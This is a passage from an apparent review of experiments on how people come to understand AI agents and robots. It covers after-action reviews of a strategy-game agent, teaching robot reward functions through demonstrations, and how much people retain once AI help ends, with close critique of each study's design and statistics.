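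*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports the same 11 sessions again and adds a second study with 22 students. Half of the new students saw the search tree, and the other half saw only its first layer, with the agent's possible purchases and a value for each. The same agent played for both groups. The researchers then counted the written statements that drew on the explanation.

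| Statements based on the explanation | Values only | Search tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Reports of faults or confusion | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

The students who saw the full tree said more about it because it contained more to discuss, so the kinds of fault students reported are more informative than how much they said. Those who saw only values objected to the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had not spent all its money. Those who saw the tree could also compare a prediction with what happened next, which let them find the agent's mistakes as well as choices they would have made differently. One student, for example, noted that the agent had wrongly predicted marines.

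Ten of the 21 students whose screens Dodge and colleagues could analyze did not use the extra information. They only moved around the diagram or zoomed in, and never opened more of the tree. Everyone in both studies used AAR/AI, so neither study can show whether the method itself helped.

### The controlled experiment

Khanna and colleagues recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. A coin flip assigned each person to the review group (33 people) or the comparison group (32). Over video call, participants trained for 30 to 40 minutes, then looked for problems at two decision points that had five faults each. They spent 10 to 40 minutes on each decision point.

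A person could earn two points per fault, one for marking the right place in the tree and one for describing what was wrong. Half a point was possible for a partial description. From these points, the researchers calculated recall, the share of the faults that a person found, and precision, the share of a person's reports that identified real faults:

recall = points / (2 × 10)

precision = points / (2 × number of reports)

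Suppose someone files 13 reports, finds and describes two faults, and locates a third without describing it correctly. They earn five points, so recall is 5/20, or 25%, and precision is 5/26, or about 19%. Reporting the same fault twice earns no extra points and lowers precision.

| Average per person | Review group | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 | p < 0.0001 |
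| Recall, all faults | 0.233 | 0.080 | d = 1.12, p < 0.0001 |
| Precision, all faults | 0.179 | 0.116 | d = 0.51, p = 0.046 |
| Recall, evaluation faults | 0.208 | 0.075 | p = 0.0035 |
| Recall, transition faults | 0.258 | 0.086 | p < 0.001 |

The difference in recall is large, and the review group did better on all ten faults. The evidence for better precision is much weaker. The difference is only just significant overall, and it isn't significant for either type of fault separately.

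Khanna and colleagues write that people in the review group were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but average recall differs only about threefold. The larger figure is an odds ratio of 5.889. Odds are the chance of finding a fault divided by the chance of missing it, so an odds ratio is always further from 1 than the ratio of the chances.

That explains only a little of the gap, because the odds ratio calculated from the two average recall figures is (0.233 / 0.767) / (0.080 / 0.920), or about 3.5. The rest probably comes from averaging the odds ratios of separate faults, some of which almost nobody in the comparison group found. If one of 32 people finds a fault in one group and six of 33 find it in the other, the odds ratio is nearly 7, even though most people in both groups missed it. One fault had no odds ratio because nobody in the comparison group found it.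 "About three times as many" is a fairer description of the result.

Even with the review questions, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, and most of their reports were wrong or incomplete. Khanna and colleagues partly attribute this to the two-hour limit on sessions. The researchers told people that anything they thought was a problem was a problem, but only the ten listed faults earned points, so correctly reporting a bad strategic choice would have lowered a person's precision score.

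The review group's higher recall came partly from filing more reports. Its average recall equals 2.3 complete faults per person, compared with 0.8 for the comparison group, or about 0.13 per report. At that rate, the review group's 13.2 reports would have yielded about 1.7 faults, which accounts for more than half of its lead. This calculation probably overstates the effect of quantity, since people tend to find the easy faults first and later reports usually yield less.

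The review group could label its reports, and 70 labels were notes such as "no problem" rather than complaints. Without these reports, the group would have filed about 11 per person, still far more than 6.3. If the researchers counted them when calculating the group's precision, they made it look worse than it was.

### What produced the difference

Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with a process for assessing the agent. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that reviewing decisions teaches people more than explanations do, because both groups had the same explanations and reviewed decisions the agent had already made.

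| | Review group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the agent's next purchase | Yes | Yes |
| Described what it did | Yes | Yes |
| Saw the search tree | Yes | Yes |
| Said why things happened and what to change | Yes | No |
| Order of work through the tree | Had to finish each row before starting another | Free |
| Could label faults | Yes | No |

The experiment therefore compared a more structured review with a less structured one. It couldn't have compared review with explanation, because the faults were visible only in the explanation. The result fits Alfieri and colleagues' finding that people learn well by discovery when they have help, and it suggests that an explanation and a recording are not enough help by themselves.

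The experiment also can't show which part of the structure mattered. The questions about causes may have made people explain the faults to themselves, as Chi's pupils did with the text on blood circulation. But the rule about finishing each row may simply have made people read more of the tree. If so, telling them to check every row might have worked as well, without any reflection. A third group that had to work row by row but didn't answer the extra questions would have separated these possibilities.

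The review group also spent significantly longer on both decision points (p = 0.025 and p = 0.013), which is natural because it had more questions to answer. The extra time may be worthwhile in practice, but the comparison group might have gained some of the same benefit by looking for as long. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the work, although 14 of the 65 people did not fill in the questionnaire that measured this.

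Labels are another possible explanation. Within the review group, people scored higher if they used more labels about AI concepts such as a bad prediction (r = 0.54), about counting (r = 0.50) or about elements of the game (r = 0.46). Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling may have helped people see a pattern behind separate faults. People who file more reports also have more chances to use such labels and to find a fault. But the number of reports can't fully explain the correlations, because other kinds of label went with slightly lower scores. It is also possible that people who already understood the tree chose better labels.

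We know even less about the value of predicting first, because every participant did it. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the series that they never isolated its effect. They asked for predictions to stop people from passively going along with whatever the agent did, but the comparison group made the same predictions and found only 8% of the faults.

The larger gap in the evidence is what people learned about the agent. Khanna and colleagues tested whether people could find faults while the search tree was on screen, but not later or with a new agent. To keep people active, they asked them to predict the agent's purchase at each of the two decision points, but did not report whether the predictions were right. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people in either group got better at predicting the agent.

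Finding these faults also depended heavily on knowing the game. Someone who knows that a base can't regain health will notice when the agent predicts that it will, even without knowing how the agent chooses its purchases. This is a good reason to have people who know a field audit the agents that work in it, but it doesn't show whether they could then predict when an agent will play badly. The researchers could have tested this by hiding the tree and asking people to pick, from a set of new positions, the ones where the agent would overlook a threat.

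All participants also knew from the start that the agent would lose. This can't explain the difference between the groups, but it may have encouraged both groups to see problems in sound decisions, as research on outcome bias predicts. An experiment could measure how much the result affected participants' reports by giving half of them a game that the agent won, with the same faults in the tree.

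### Longer games

Khanna and colleagues chose the two decision points for their participants, but someone reviewing an agent in practice also has to choose which of its many decisions to examine. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extended AAR/AI to help with this choice by repeating its questions at three levels. The assessor first looks at charts of the whole game and notes when something interesting happened, then predicts and watches single decisions from that part of the game, and finally opens the search tree for the decisions that are still puzzling.

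The researchers illustrate the method with an imagined user, Jane, who knows the game but not AI. She sees on a chart that the agent's bottom base starts to lose health rapidly at decision point 13. Using another chart, she goes back to point 11, where the enemy bought nine marines in the bottom lane although the agent had predicted a single immortal. She expects the agent to defend that lane, but it builds in the top one. The search tree shows that the agent gave most of its options a 98% or 99% chance of winning, so she concludes that it underestimated the threat.

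Jane then finds two purchases at point 13 that differ by one marine, yet the predicted chance of winning is 98.7% for one and 0.5% for the other. She blames the transition function. She may be right, but the symptom is the same as in line 1C of the controlled experiment, where the evaluation function was at fault. She would have to compare the predicted states to tell which function is wrong. If the states are nearly identical, the fault is probably in the evaluation function, and if they are very different, the transition function is the more likely cause. An assessor can therefore find a fault and still misdiagnose it, even in an example that the tool's designers made up.

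Because Jane starts from the loss and works backwards, she will tend to find decisions that look bad in light of the result, and is less likely to examine a poor decision that the enemy failed to exploit. Adding a few decisions chosen at random, and some from games the agent won, would give her a more balanced picture of the agent's behaviour. Tabatabai and colleagues present no test of whether the three levels help real users find more faults or understand the agent better.

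### A replay that people can question

A newer tool lets people ask about the replay in their own words. Gu, Siu and colleagues built it for a task in the video game Minecraft, where a person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together. They call the method After-Action Explanation (*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, 2025).

After the task, the person watches two synchronized videos, one from their own point of view and one from the agent's. Marks on the timeline show where the agent made decisions. A chat window next to the videos connects to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. With each question, the model receives a description of the mission and the agent, a log of events, and the current point in the video, but not the video itself.

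In Gu and colleagues' example, the agent keeps chopping wood although the person already has enough for the whole house, and the person asks which phase of its rules the agent was in then. One of the two agents that Gu and colleagues provide follows a decision tree with five phases and switches phase as the house nears completion. The answer could therefore help the person anticipate what that agent will do in the next game.

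The chat can serve as review or explanation, depending on how someone uses it. Someone who guesses why the agent chopped so much wood and then asks a question to check that guess is doing retrospective review, while someone who simply asks the agent why is getting a post-hoc explanation. Researchers could use the records of people's questions to tell which they did, then compare how well each group later predicted the agent's behavior.

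The answers can also be wrong. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects that used language models to explain robots' behavior from their logs. One had significant trouble with accuracy, and the other gave users clear explanations that were not always correct. A fluent but false answer could do more harm than no answer, since the person may stop looking for the real reason.

Nobody has yet shown that After-Action Explanation helps people learn. Gu and colleagues propose a study but report no results. People would build a house three times, and after each attempt they would either use the tool or not. The researchers would measure how well and how smoothly the team worked. They also suggest adding random errors to the agent's perception, decisions or movements to see whether people can tell why it behaved unexpectedly.

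That last measure would be the most useful for studying what people understand, since the house may go up faster simply because they have become better builders. The plan would also need a different comparison group. If people without the tool do nothing between games, any advantage could come from the extra time tool users spend thinking about the task. Giving the comparison group the same videos for the same length of time, without the chat, would show what the answers add.

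Experiments that debrief people about an AI teammate and then test what they know about it seem to be very rare, and there is no clear example from 2025 or 2026. The study by Bowers and colleagues comes close in its setting, since people flew missions alongside an agent, but it compared ways of preparing them beforehand. The researchers interviewed all participants afterwards about the agent and what they had learned about it, which probably prompted some reflection. But they did this after the quiz about the agent's behavior, so the scores can't show whether the interview taught participants anything. Interviewing a random half of them before the quiz would have made the study a small experiment on debriefing.

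## Experiments that teach a robot's policy and test whether people remember it

The AAR/AI experiments tested what people noticed while they could see the agent's search tree. A series of studies from Carnegie Mellon University comes closer to testing understanding. People watch a simulated robot choose its path in several places, then predict the path it will take in places they haven't seen. One study tested them again about a day later, which the earlier ones had not done.

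### What a path reveals

The robots in these studies choose by adding up points. Every feature that matters to a robot, such as a patch of mud or a step taken, has a weight, and the robot takes the path with the highest total. Researchers call this set of weights the reward function. Someone who watches the robot can reason backwards from its choices to its weights, a process called inverse reinforcement learning. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, build their teaching method on one inequality. In simplified notation, it is:

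w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, one for each feature. μ_shown lists how much of each feature the robot's path contains, such as one mud patch and six steps, and μ_alternative is the same list for a path it could have taken instead. The left-hand side is the sum of the differences between the two lists, each multiplied by its feature's weight. (In the full version, the counts are averages over chance outcomes, and later steps can count for less.) The inequality means that the path the robot chose must be worth at least as much to it as the alternative. Each demonstration, meaning a path that the learner watches, therefore rules out all weightings under which another path would have been better.

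In an invented example, a robot loses 1 point for each step and an unknown number of points, m, for crossing a mud patch. The weights for mud and steps are then w = (−m, −1).

| What the robot does | Difference in (mud, steps) | Inequality | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 2 extra steps to avoid a mud patch | (−1, +2) | m − 2 ≥ 0 | Mud costs at least 2 |
| Crosses a mud patch to save 4 steps | (+1, −4) | −m + 4 ≥ 0 | Mud costs at most 4 |

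Now the robot reaches a patch of mud it could avoid with three extra steps. It will go round if mud costs more than 3 and drive through if mud costs less, and what the learner has seen is consistent with either action. Someone who was told "mud costs 3.5" can predict that it will go round.

Watching for longer helps only if the robot faces a new kind of choice. After watching a hundred more two-step detours, the learner would still know only that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4. One three-step detour would show what the robot does in that case, but the exact penalty could still be anywhere from 3 to 4. The learner can't work out the overall scale of the weights from any path, because a robot with penalties of 7 for mud and 2 for a step behaves exactly like one with penalties of 3.5 and 1.

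Some of this uncertainty is harmless. In the grid worlds of these studies, the robot moves only up, down, left or right, so two routes between the same squares always differ in length by an even number of steps. A three-step detour can't occur, so learners don't need to be able to predict it.

Watching the robot can also reveal a problem that its stated weights don't show. Suppose the robot drives through mud that it could have avoided with one extra step. By the inequality, the penalty for mud is then at most 1, which contradicts the earlier two-step detour. No fixed penalty explains both choices, so perhaps the robot failed to detect the second patch, or its choices also depend on something else. A person who knows only that the penalty is 3.5 has no reason to suspect either problem.

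The method assumes that the robot always takes the best path according to its own weights, and that the learner knows which features have weights. Lee and colleagues told their participants the features, so they only had to work out the weights. The trainee reviewing the delivery robot's detour has a harder task, because nobody has told him that crowds matter. Several unknown weights make the task even harder, which may be why people who watched a single faulty movement in Merker and colleagues' experiment often focused on the wrong aim.

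### Choosing what people watch

People don't do this reasoning exactly, and Huang, Held and colleagues, in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, account for that when choosing which examples of a robot's behavior to show people. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the value of a demonstration depends on the learner, and define an informative demonstration as one that differs strongly from what the learner expects. Someone who has seen the two-step detour may think the robot avoids all mud, so watching it cross a patch to save four steps will teach her more than another detour would.

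Lee's PhD thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), which covers several of these studies, reports that people did worst with the demonstrations that were most informative for an ideal learner, and also rated them the least informative. A later version of the method chose demonstrations based on what people would probably expect at each stage. This improved people's predictions in difficult cases but worsened them in easy ones, perhaps because the lessons moved on before people had absorbed the basics.

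The participants in these studies saw examples chosen by a program that already knew the robot's weights, but someone who reviews a robot's log after the fact will mostly see paths that teach them nothing new. The results therefore show what people can learn from well-chosen decisions, and people reviewing a log on their own would probably learn less.

### Demonstrations, tests and remedial lessons

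Lee and colleagues addressed this by testing people during the lessons and adapting the teaching to their answers, which they call closed-loop teaching. Their program keeps a large set of possible weightings, each representing something the learner might believe. After each demonstration or test answer, it lowers the probability of the weightings that don't fit, especially those that fit worst. It then predicts what a person with the remaining beliefs would expect the robot to do, and searches for a demonstration that would surprise them.

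The researchers recruited 206 people online and analyzed 204 of them, 68 in each of three groups. Everyone learned about two robots. In the delivery game, the robot carries a package to a destination, loses points for mud and gains points for recharging its battery. In the skateboard game, the robot has to reach a goal and loses fewer points for moving if it fetches a skateboard or follows a marked path. Abstract shapes and colors stood in for the objects so that people couldn't use common sense about mud or batteries.

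The first group only watched demonstrations. The second group also took a test after each lesson, in which they predicted the robot's path in a new place and saw the correct path if they were wrong. The third group got the same tests and feedback, but after a mistake they also watched another demonstration and took further tests until they answered correctly. In every group, the median number of demonstrations and tests combined was 11 for the delivery game and 22 for the skateboard game.

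Everyone then predicted the robot's path in six new places for each game. The researchers measured how far each answer fell short of the best path:

regret = R(best path) − R(person's path)

where R is the total reward according to the robot's real weights. A perfect prediction has a regret of 0, and a near miss has a low regret.

| Average regret (lower is better) | Demonstrations only | With tests and feedback | With remedial lessons as well |
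|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skateboard game | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Both games | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The group with remedial lessons had 43% less regret than the group that only watched (p = 0.027), and most of that gap came from the skateboard game. The group with tests and feedback but no remedial lessons did not differ significantly from either other group. Its average regret suggests that tests and feedback produced most of the benefit (0.13 of the 0.18 reduction), but the experiment can't establish this.

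The 43% reflects a small absolute difference. If the weights are scaled as Lee's thesis describes, one wasted step carries a penalty of about 0.21 in the delivery game and 0.72 in the skateboard game. On that scale, remedial lessons saved people the equivalent of about a quarter of a step per prediction in the delivery game and two-fifths of a step in the skateboard game.

The thesis also reports that Lee first checked whether people had predicted a best path exactly, found no significant differences, and then chose regret as a finer measure. Regret is a sensible choice because it distinguishes small mistakes from large ones, but choosing it after another measure showed no significant differences makes a chance finding more likely. The researchers also ran the group with remedial lessons first, to find out how many demonstrations and tests to give the other groups. They therefore did not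 randomly assign people between that group and the others, and those who signed up earlier may have differed from those who signed up later.

The three groups gave similar ratings of their understanding of the robot (p = 0.41), so people did not seem to notice the benefit. In the skateboard game, people who had tests but no remedial lessons found the teaching harder to use than those who only watched (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5), and several of them asked for more demonstrations. It may be frustrating to learn that you have misunderstood something and then get no further help.

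Closed-loop teaching can evidently improve people's predictions of the robot while leaving many of them unable to say what it is trying to gain or avoid. At the end of each game, Lee asked people to guess the weights, and scored only whether they knew which features gained points and which lost them. Just over half of the answers were correct (111 of 202 in the delivery game and 107 of 200 in the skateboard game).

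Every group in this experiment saw demonstrations, so it can't be used to measure how much people learn from watching them. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) included a group that saw none until the end. The participants, 26 university staff and students, taught a simulated robot to reach a goal by steering it along example paths. After each round of teaching, the other group watched five of the robot's own attempts, including failures. Both groups predicted the robot's next move from some random positions and the goal it would eventually reach from others.

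The researchers report that watching the attempts improved people's understanding of the robot. But it also improved their teaching, and each person predicted the behavior of the robot they had trained. A well-trained robot that reaches the goal from almost anywhere is easier to predict than one that wanders. If both groups had made predictions about the same robot, the results would have shown whether people understood it better or only had an easier robot to understand.

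### Telling people the weights

A designer could also show people the weights instead of demonstrations. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, plan an experiment to compare the two approaches. They predict that explanations in terms of features and weights will work better for simple problems and demonstrations for complicated ones, partly because people may understand every weight but be unable to turn the weights into a plan.

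According to Lee's thesis, telling people the weights worked best in both settings of Sanneman and Shah's later experiment, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, on objective tests and in people's own opinions. The thesis compares this approach with a method that shows people the situations where the gap between the agent's best and worst actions is largest.

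Lee found the opposite with the delivery and skateboard games. Of three groups of 68 people, one saw the weights as numbers and a bar chart, one had closed-loop teaching with remedial lessons, and one had both. People who had been shown the weights could still see them throughout the test, so they didn't have to remember them.

| | Told the weights | Closed-loop teaching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
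| Regret, delivery game | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Regret, skateboard game | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Regret, both games | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Rated understanding (out of 5) | 4.21 | 3.65 | 4.19 |
| Rated ease of use (out of 5) | 3.76 | 3.25 | 3.22 |

Across both games, people who were only told the weights did significantly worse than each of the other groups (p < 0.001). In the delivery game alone, they did worse than people who received closed-loop teaching, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

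The skateboard game shows why people could have all the weights in front of them and still predict badly. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's reward, but the robot gets back 0.825 if it is riding the skateboard and 0.4875 if it is on the marked path. In an invented layout, the goal is six steps away. The skateboard is three steps away, and the goal is five steps from there. A route entirely along the marked path takes eight steps.

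| Route | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight there | 6 × 1 | 6.00 |
| Fetch the skateboard | 3 × 1, plus 1 to pick it up, plus 5 × 0.175 | 4.88 |
| Follow the marked path | 8 × 0.5125 | 4.10 |

The robot follows the marked path, although the skateboard has the better weight and walking is shorter. A person who concludes from the bar chart that the robot prefers skateboards will predict the wrong route. To predict correctly, they have to find all the plausible routes and add up the score for each. Lee cites a similar result from an experiment on apartment prices, in which people who saw the full details of a model with eight features were the worst at predicting its outputs.

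However, the comparison put the people who were told the weights at a disadvantage, because they got much less teaching. They went straight from the page of weights to a short questionnaire and then the test, while the others had dozens of demonstrations and practice tests. One of the people who had only the weights asked for an example puzzle with the best moves.

People who were told the weights and also had closed-loop teaching made far better predictions than people who were only told the weights (0.22 against 0.66). Adding the weights to closed-loop teaching made no significant difference to people's predictions (0.22 against 0.24). So practice helped people who knew the weights, but there is no clear evidence that the weights gave any further benefit.

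In the second comparison, people may not have been randomly assigned between closed-loop teaching and the other two conditions. The thesis describes random assignment to three groups, but its tables list closed-loop teaching only once for this experiment and the earlier one, with the same averages. This suggests that Lee reused the earlier group.

A rough comparison with the earlier experiment comes closer to comparing watching with being told. People who only watched demonstrations had a regret of 0.21 in the delivery game and 0.62 in the skateboard game, compared with 0.25 and 1.07 for people who were only told the weights. Watching looks about as good as being told in the easier game and better in the harder one. However, the two groups took part in different experiments, and Lee did not test the difference.

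The choice of demonstrations and the tests could both help explain why Sanneman and Shah got a different result. Lee's demonstrations were chosen to show how the robot trades one feature off against another, whereas a situation with a big gap between the best and worst actions may only show the robot avoiding an obvious disaster. Two of the four measures in Sanneman and Shah's 2021 plan ask people to describe the features and their relative importance, which gives an advantage to people who have just read the weights. The other two ask people to choose or draw good paths, and Lee's main test asked only for paths.

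In Lee's experiment, people who were told the weights felt they understood the robot much better than people who had closed-loop teaching, but they predicted its behavior much worse. They rated their understanding before the test could show them their mistakes. Lee points out that people who overrate their understanding may stop learning too early. This is the clearest case so far of self-ratings failing to reflect how well people can predict a robot.

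Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared the same two approaches in *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a task where a person and a robot clear a table together. People who got a score sheet were the worst at identifying the team's strategy from a list, and those who had watched easy demonstrations performed the task best. But the pilot had only 12 people in four groups, so each average comes from three people and tells us very little. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2025) have since published a journal article on combining the two approaches, *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication*.

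### Testing people again a day later

All of these experiments tested people in the same session as the lessons. Narayan's thesis, dated May 2025 and posted online in August 2026, added a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan examined whether two methods that work in classrooms, self-explanation and correcting erroneous examples, also help people remember a robot's policy.

Narayan used Lee's demonstrations and two similar games, with a taxi robot on a grid of 12 squares and a skateboard robot on a grid of 30. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and faced the same practice cases in between, but the practice tests took three forms:

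- The control group predicted the robot's path.
- The self-explanation group predicted the path and wrote down their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, drew the correct path and explained that too.

People in all three groups who made a mistake saw the correct path next to their own. Narayan based the wrong paths on the most common misconceptions in the answers of Lee's participants. For example, some participants had sent the robot through mud because they thought the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps. One erroneous example made the same mistake, and the person correcting it had to work out that the robot would go around the mud.

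Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 came back for the second test. In both tests, people predicted the robot's path in new places and did not have to write explanations. Narayan shows the group averages in charts and reports the following p-values for the differences between the groups.

| | First test | Test 24 to 36 hours later | Change between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths predicted correctly | p = 0.53 | p = 0.87 | p = 0.59 |
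| Regret | p = 0.70 | p = 0.93 | p = 0.23 |

None of these differences is close to significant. Narayan nevertheless writes in the abstract that the findings "suggest" that explaining one's reasoning and viewing incorrect demonstrations improve retention. This claim is based on the direction of the changes. The self-explanation and erroneous-example groups predicted slightly more paths correctly on the second test than on the first, while the control group predicted fewer. Regret fell most in the self-explanation group and rose in the control group.

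This pattern is weak evidence, because the control group would still come last about a third of the time if the three methods worked equally well. Dropouts weaken the comparison further. Two of the 14 people in the control group and two of the 12 in the erroneous-example group did not return, compared with five of the 13 in the self-explanation group. The self-explanation group also had the largest fall in regret, but its members who returned may have been the keener learners.

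People also rarely know more a day after a lesson than they did right after it. The first test gave everyone extra practice, which could have helped on the second. Some of the rise may also be chance, since a group that happens to do badly on the first test will tend to do better on the next one. A day may be too short for people to forget much, which would leave little forgetting for a better method to prevent.

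The thesis doesn't show that the methods fail, either. Suppose correcting erroneous examples helps people remember a robot's policy as much as it helped Adams and colleagues' pupils remember mathematics (d = 0.62). An experiment with ten people in one group and 12 in the other would then produce a significant difference less than a third of the time. Narayan suggests that a follow-up would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. An effect of this size would be significant about half of the time with 20 per group, and nearly four times in five with 40.

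Some people may also have made little use of the methods. Narayan notes that some explanations were short or nonsensical. The groups that had to write explanations did not rate the learning as significantly more taxing than the control group did (p = 0.35), which is surprising if they were doing the extra thinking. They did not rate the lessons as significantly more helpful either (p = 0.25).

A larger version of this experiment would still answer only part of the question about review and explanation. The control group was already learning actively, since it watched demonstrations, predicted paths and saw the correct answers. The experiment therefore tests whether further reflection adds anything. Narayan would have needed a fourth group that read the weights and then took both tests without seeing them to find out whether people remember more from working out a policy than from being told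 it.

Two coders sorted 363 of the written explanations into five types and agreed on 78% of those they both coded. Narayan then classified each of the 25 people in the two explaining groups by the type that person used most.

| Type of explanation | What people wrote about | People who mostly used it |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the weights | Costs, rewards and trade-offs | 15 |
| Procedural | The task or its instructions | 4 |
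| Understanding | How confused or confident they felt | 3 |
| Imitation | What the robot did in earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | Anything else | 1 |

One person who was inferring the weights explained that a green shape wasn't worth the longer route needed to fetch it. Another was testing a theory about what green was worth. The people who inferred the weights generally predicted the robot better than the others on both tests. Narayan suggests that teachers should perhaps encourage this kind of reasoning, but recognizes that people who reason this way may just be better at the task. It is also easier to write about trade-offs once you understand them, and two imitators are too few to compare with any other group.

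The explanations support the idea that many people look for a robot's priorities instead of just copying its movements, but they don't show that people infer those priorities accurately. Narayan's coders recorded whether someone wrote about costs and rewards, and a person can write about both and be wrong. In Lee's experiment, nearly half of the guesses were wrong even about what gained points and what lost them.

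## Experiments on what people retain of a task after AI help ends

Few experiments on understanding AI agents test people after taking the explanation away. Researchers who study AI advice more often test people after the help ends, because they want to know whether people who rely on AI can manage on their own. Their experiments measure skill at a task, such as comparing meals or solving fraction problems, so they apply only by analogy to learning how an agent behaves.

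People can perform worse when AI help stops without having lost a skill. Suppose a woman answers 60% of questions correctly before she practises with an AI. Afterwards she gets 90% with the AI and 70% without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) calls the 20-point gap between 90% and 70% the tool-removal cost. It measures how much the AI is helping her now, and she has still learned something, because she started at 60%. But if she would have reached 80% by practising without the AI, using it reduced her learning by ten points. Trattner wants researchers to measure this second gap after a delay and with new questions. Most of the experiments below used new questions but tested people within minutes, so they provide little evidence of what anyone would remember a week later.

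### Explanations with and without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran three online experiments in which people judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fiber. Each question depended on one of eight facts, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact appeared in three different pairs of meals. The first pair tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned. Questions about different facts were mixed together, and half of the people finished within about six minutes.

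The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved, with their score on the first questions as the baseline. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has a gain of 0.5. For people who got worse, the researchers divided the drop by the starting score instead. Each person had only two or three facts for each kind of help, which slightly inflates the measure. With two facts, people who always answer 70% of questions correctly and learn nothing would still average a gain of about 0.08. Differences between conditions are therefore more informative than how far each gain is from zero.

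Every participant received three kinds of help. In one, they learned only whether their answer was correct. In another, they also read a one-sentence explanation. The third came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, whose design changed from one experiment to the next.

| | Experiment 1 (251 people) | Experiment 2 (268 people) | Experiment 3 (221 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI provided | Recommendation and explanation before the choice | Recommendation and explanation after a first choice, which people could then change | Explanation before the choice, without a recommendation |
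| Gain with the AI | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.342 |
| Gain with "correct" or "not quite" only | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Gain with "correct" or "not quite" and an explanation | 0.325 | 0.354 | 0.320 |

All three AI designs helped people answer the question they were working on, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than simple feedback did (r = 0.23, where 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one). A replication with a new sample of 270 or 300 people (the paper gives both figures) supported these conclusions.

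In Experiment 2, people chose before reading the explanation, both with the AI and with ordinary feedback. They learned nothing extra from the AI but a good deal from the feedback (r = 0.28 for the difference), so moving the explanation after the choice was not enough to help them learn. In Experiment 3, people learned about as much from an explanation before the choice as from one that came afterwards with feedback, so putting it first did not reduce learning.

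A likely reason is that the recommendation let people skip the explanation. After choosing the wrong meal, they could switch to the one the Meal Assistant recommended without taking in the fact about avocados, and their final answers did improve substantially. When they had only the fact, they had to work out for themselves which meal it favored. Gajos and Mamykina suggest other possible reasons. For example, people may pay more attention to feedback on their answer than to optional advice, or take an explanation less seriously when it comes from an AI.

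No experiment included both an AI that recommended an answer and one that only explained, so comparing them means comparing people from different experiments. A green arrow on the screen also pointed to the recommended answer when there was one and to the explanation when there wasn't, which may have led more people to read the explanation when it appeared alone. People who enjoy mental effort learned more from the explanation alone than people who don't (0.388 against 0.255).

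### Explanations that taught people despite a recommendation

A recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, doesn't exercise much, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons for choosing pilates. A contrastive explanation starts with the exercise many people would choose, resistance training, and then gives the reasons pilates is better for her flexibility.

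The researchers trained a model on other people's answers to predict the exercise that most people would wrongly choose, so that the explanation could address a likely misconception. For comparison, one group saw a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise. Another group chose first, and the AI then compared its recommendation with their choice. The analysis covered 628 people, who each made five choices alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, if any, and then five more alone.

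| Group | Correct choices at the end, without AI | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | d = 0.30, not significant |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | d = 0.40 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 43% | d = 0.47 |
| Contrast with the predicted wrong choice | 47% | d = 0.65 |

(The percentages take account of how well people did at the start.) People learned significantly more when the explanation contrasted the recommendation with the predicted wrong choice than when they got an ordinary explanation (d = 0.35). Contrasting the recommendation with their own choice did not teach them significantly more than an ordinary explanation (d = 0.16), although they still learned more than people who had no AI.

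This appears to conflict with the meal experiments, where people also chose first, then saw a recommendation with an explanation, and learned nothing extra. One difference is that the exercise explanations addressed the choice the person had just made. People also saw 14 of these explanations, which repeatedly covered the same three considerations (intensity, goals and preferences), whereas people in the meal experiments had help with each fact only once. Even the ordinary explanation may have taught people something about exercise. Its effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the uncorrected 95% interval ran from 0.03 to 0.57.

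The comparison with the group that had no AI may slightly favor the AI groups. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than 20% of their choices right with AI help, but they describe no such rule for people without AI. The exclusions shouldn't have much effect on the comparisons among the AI groups.

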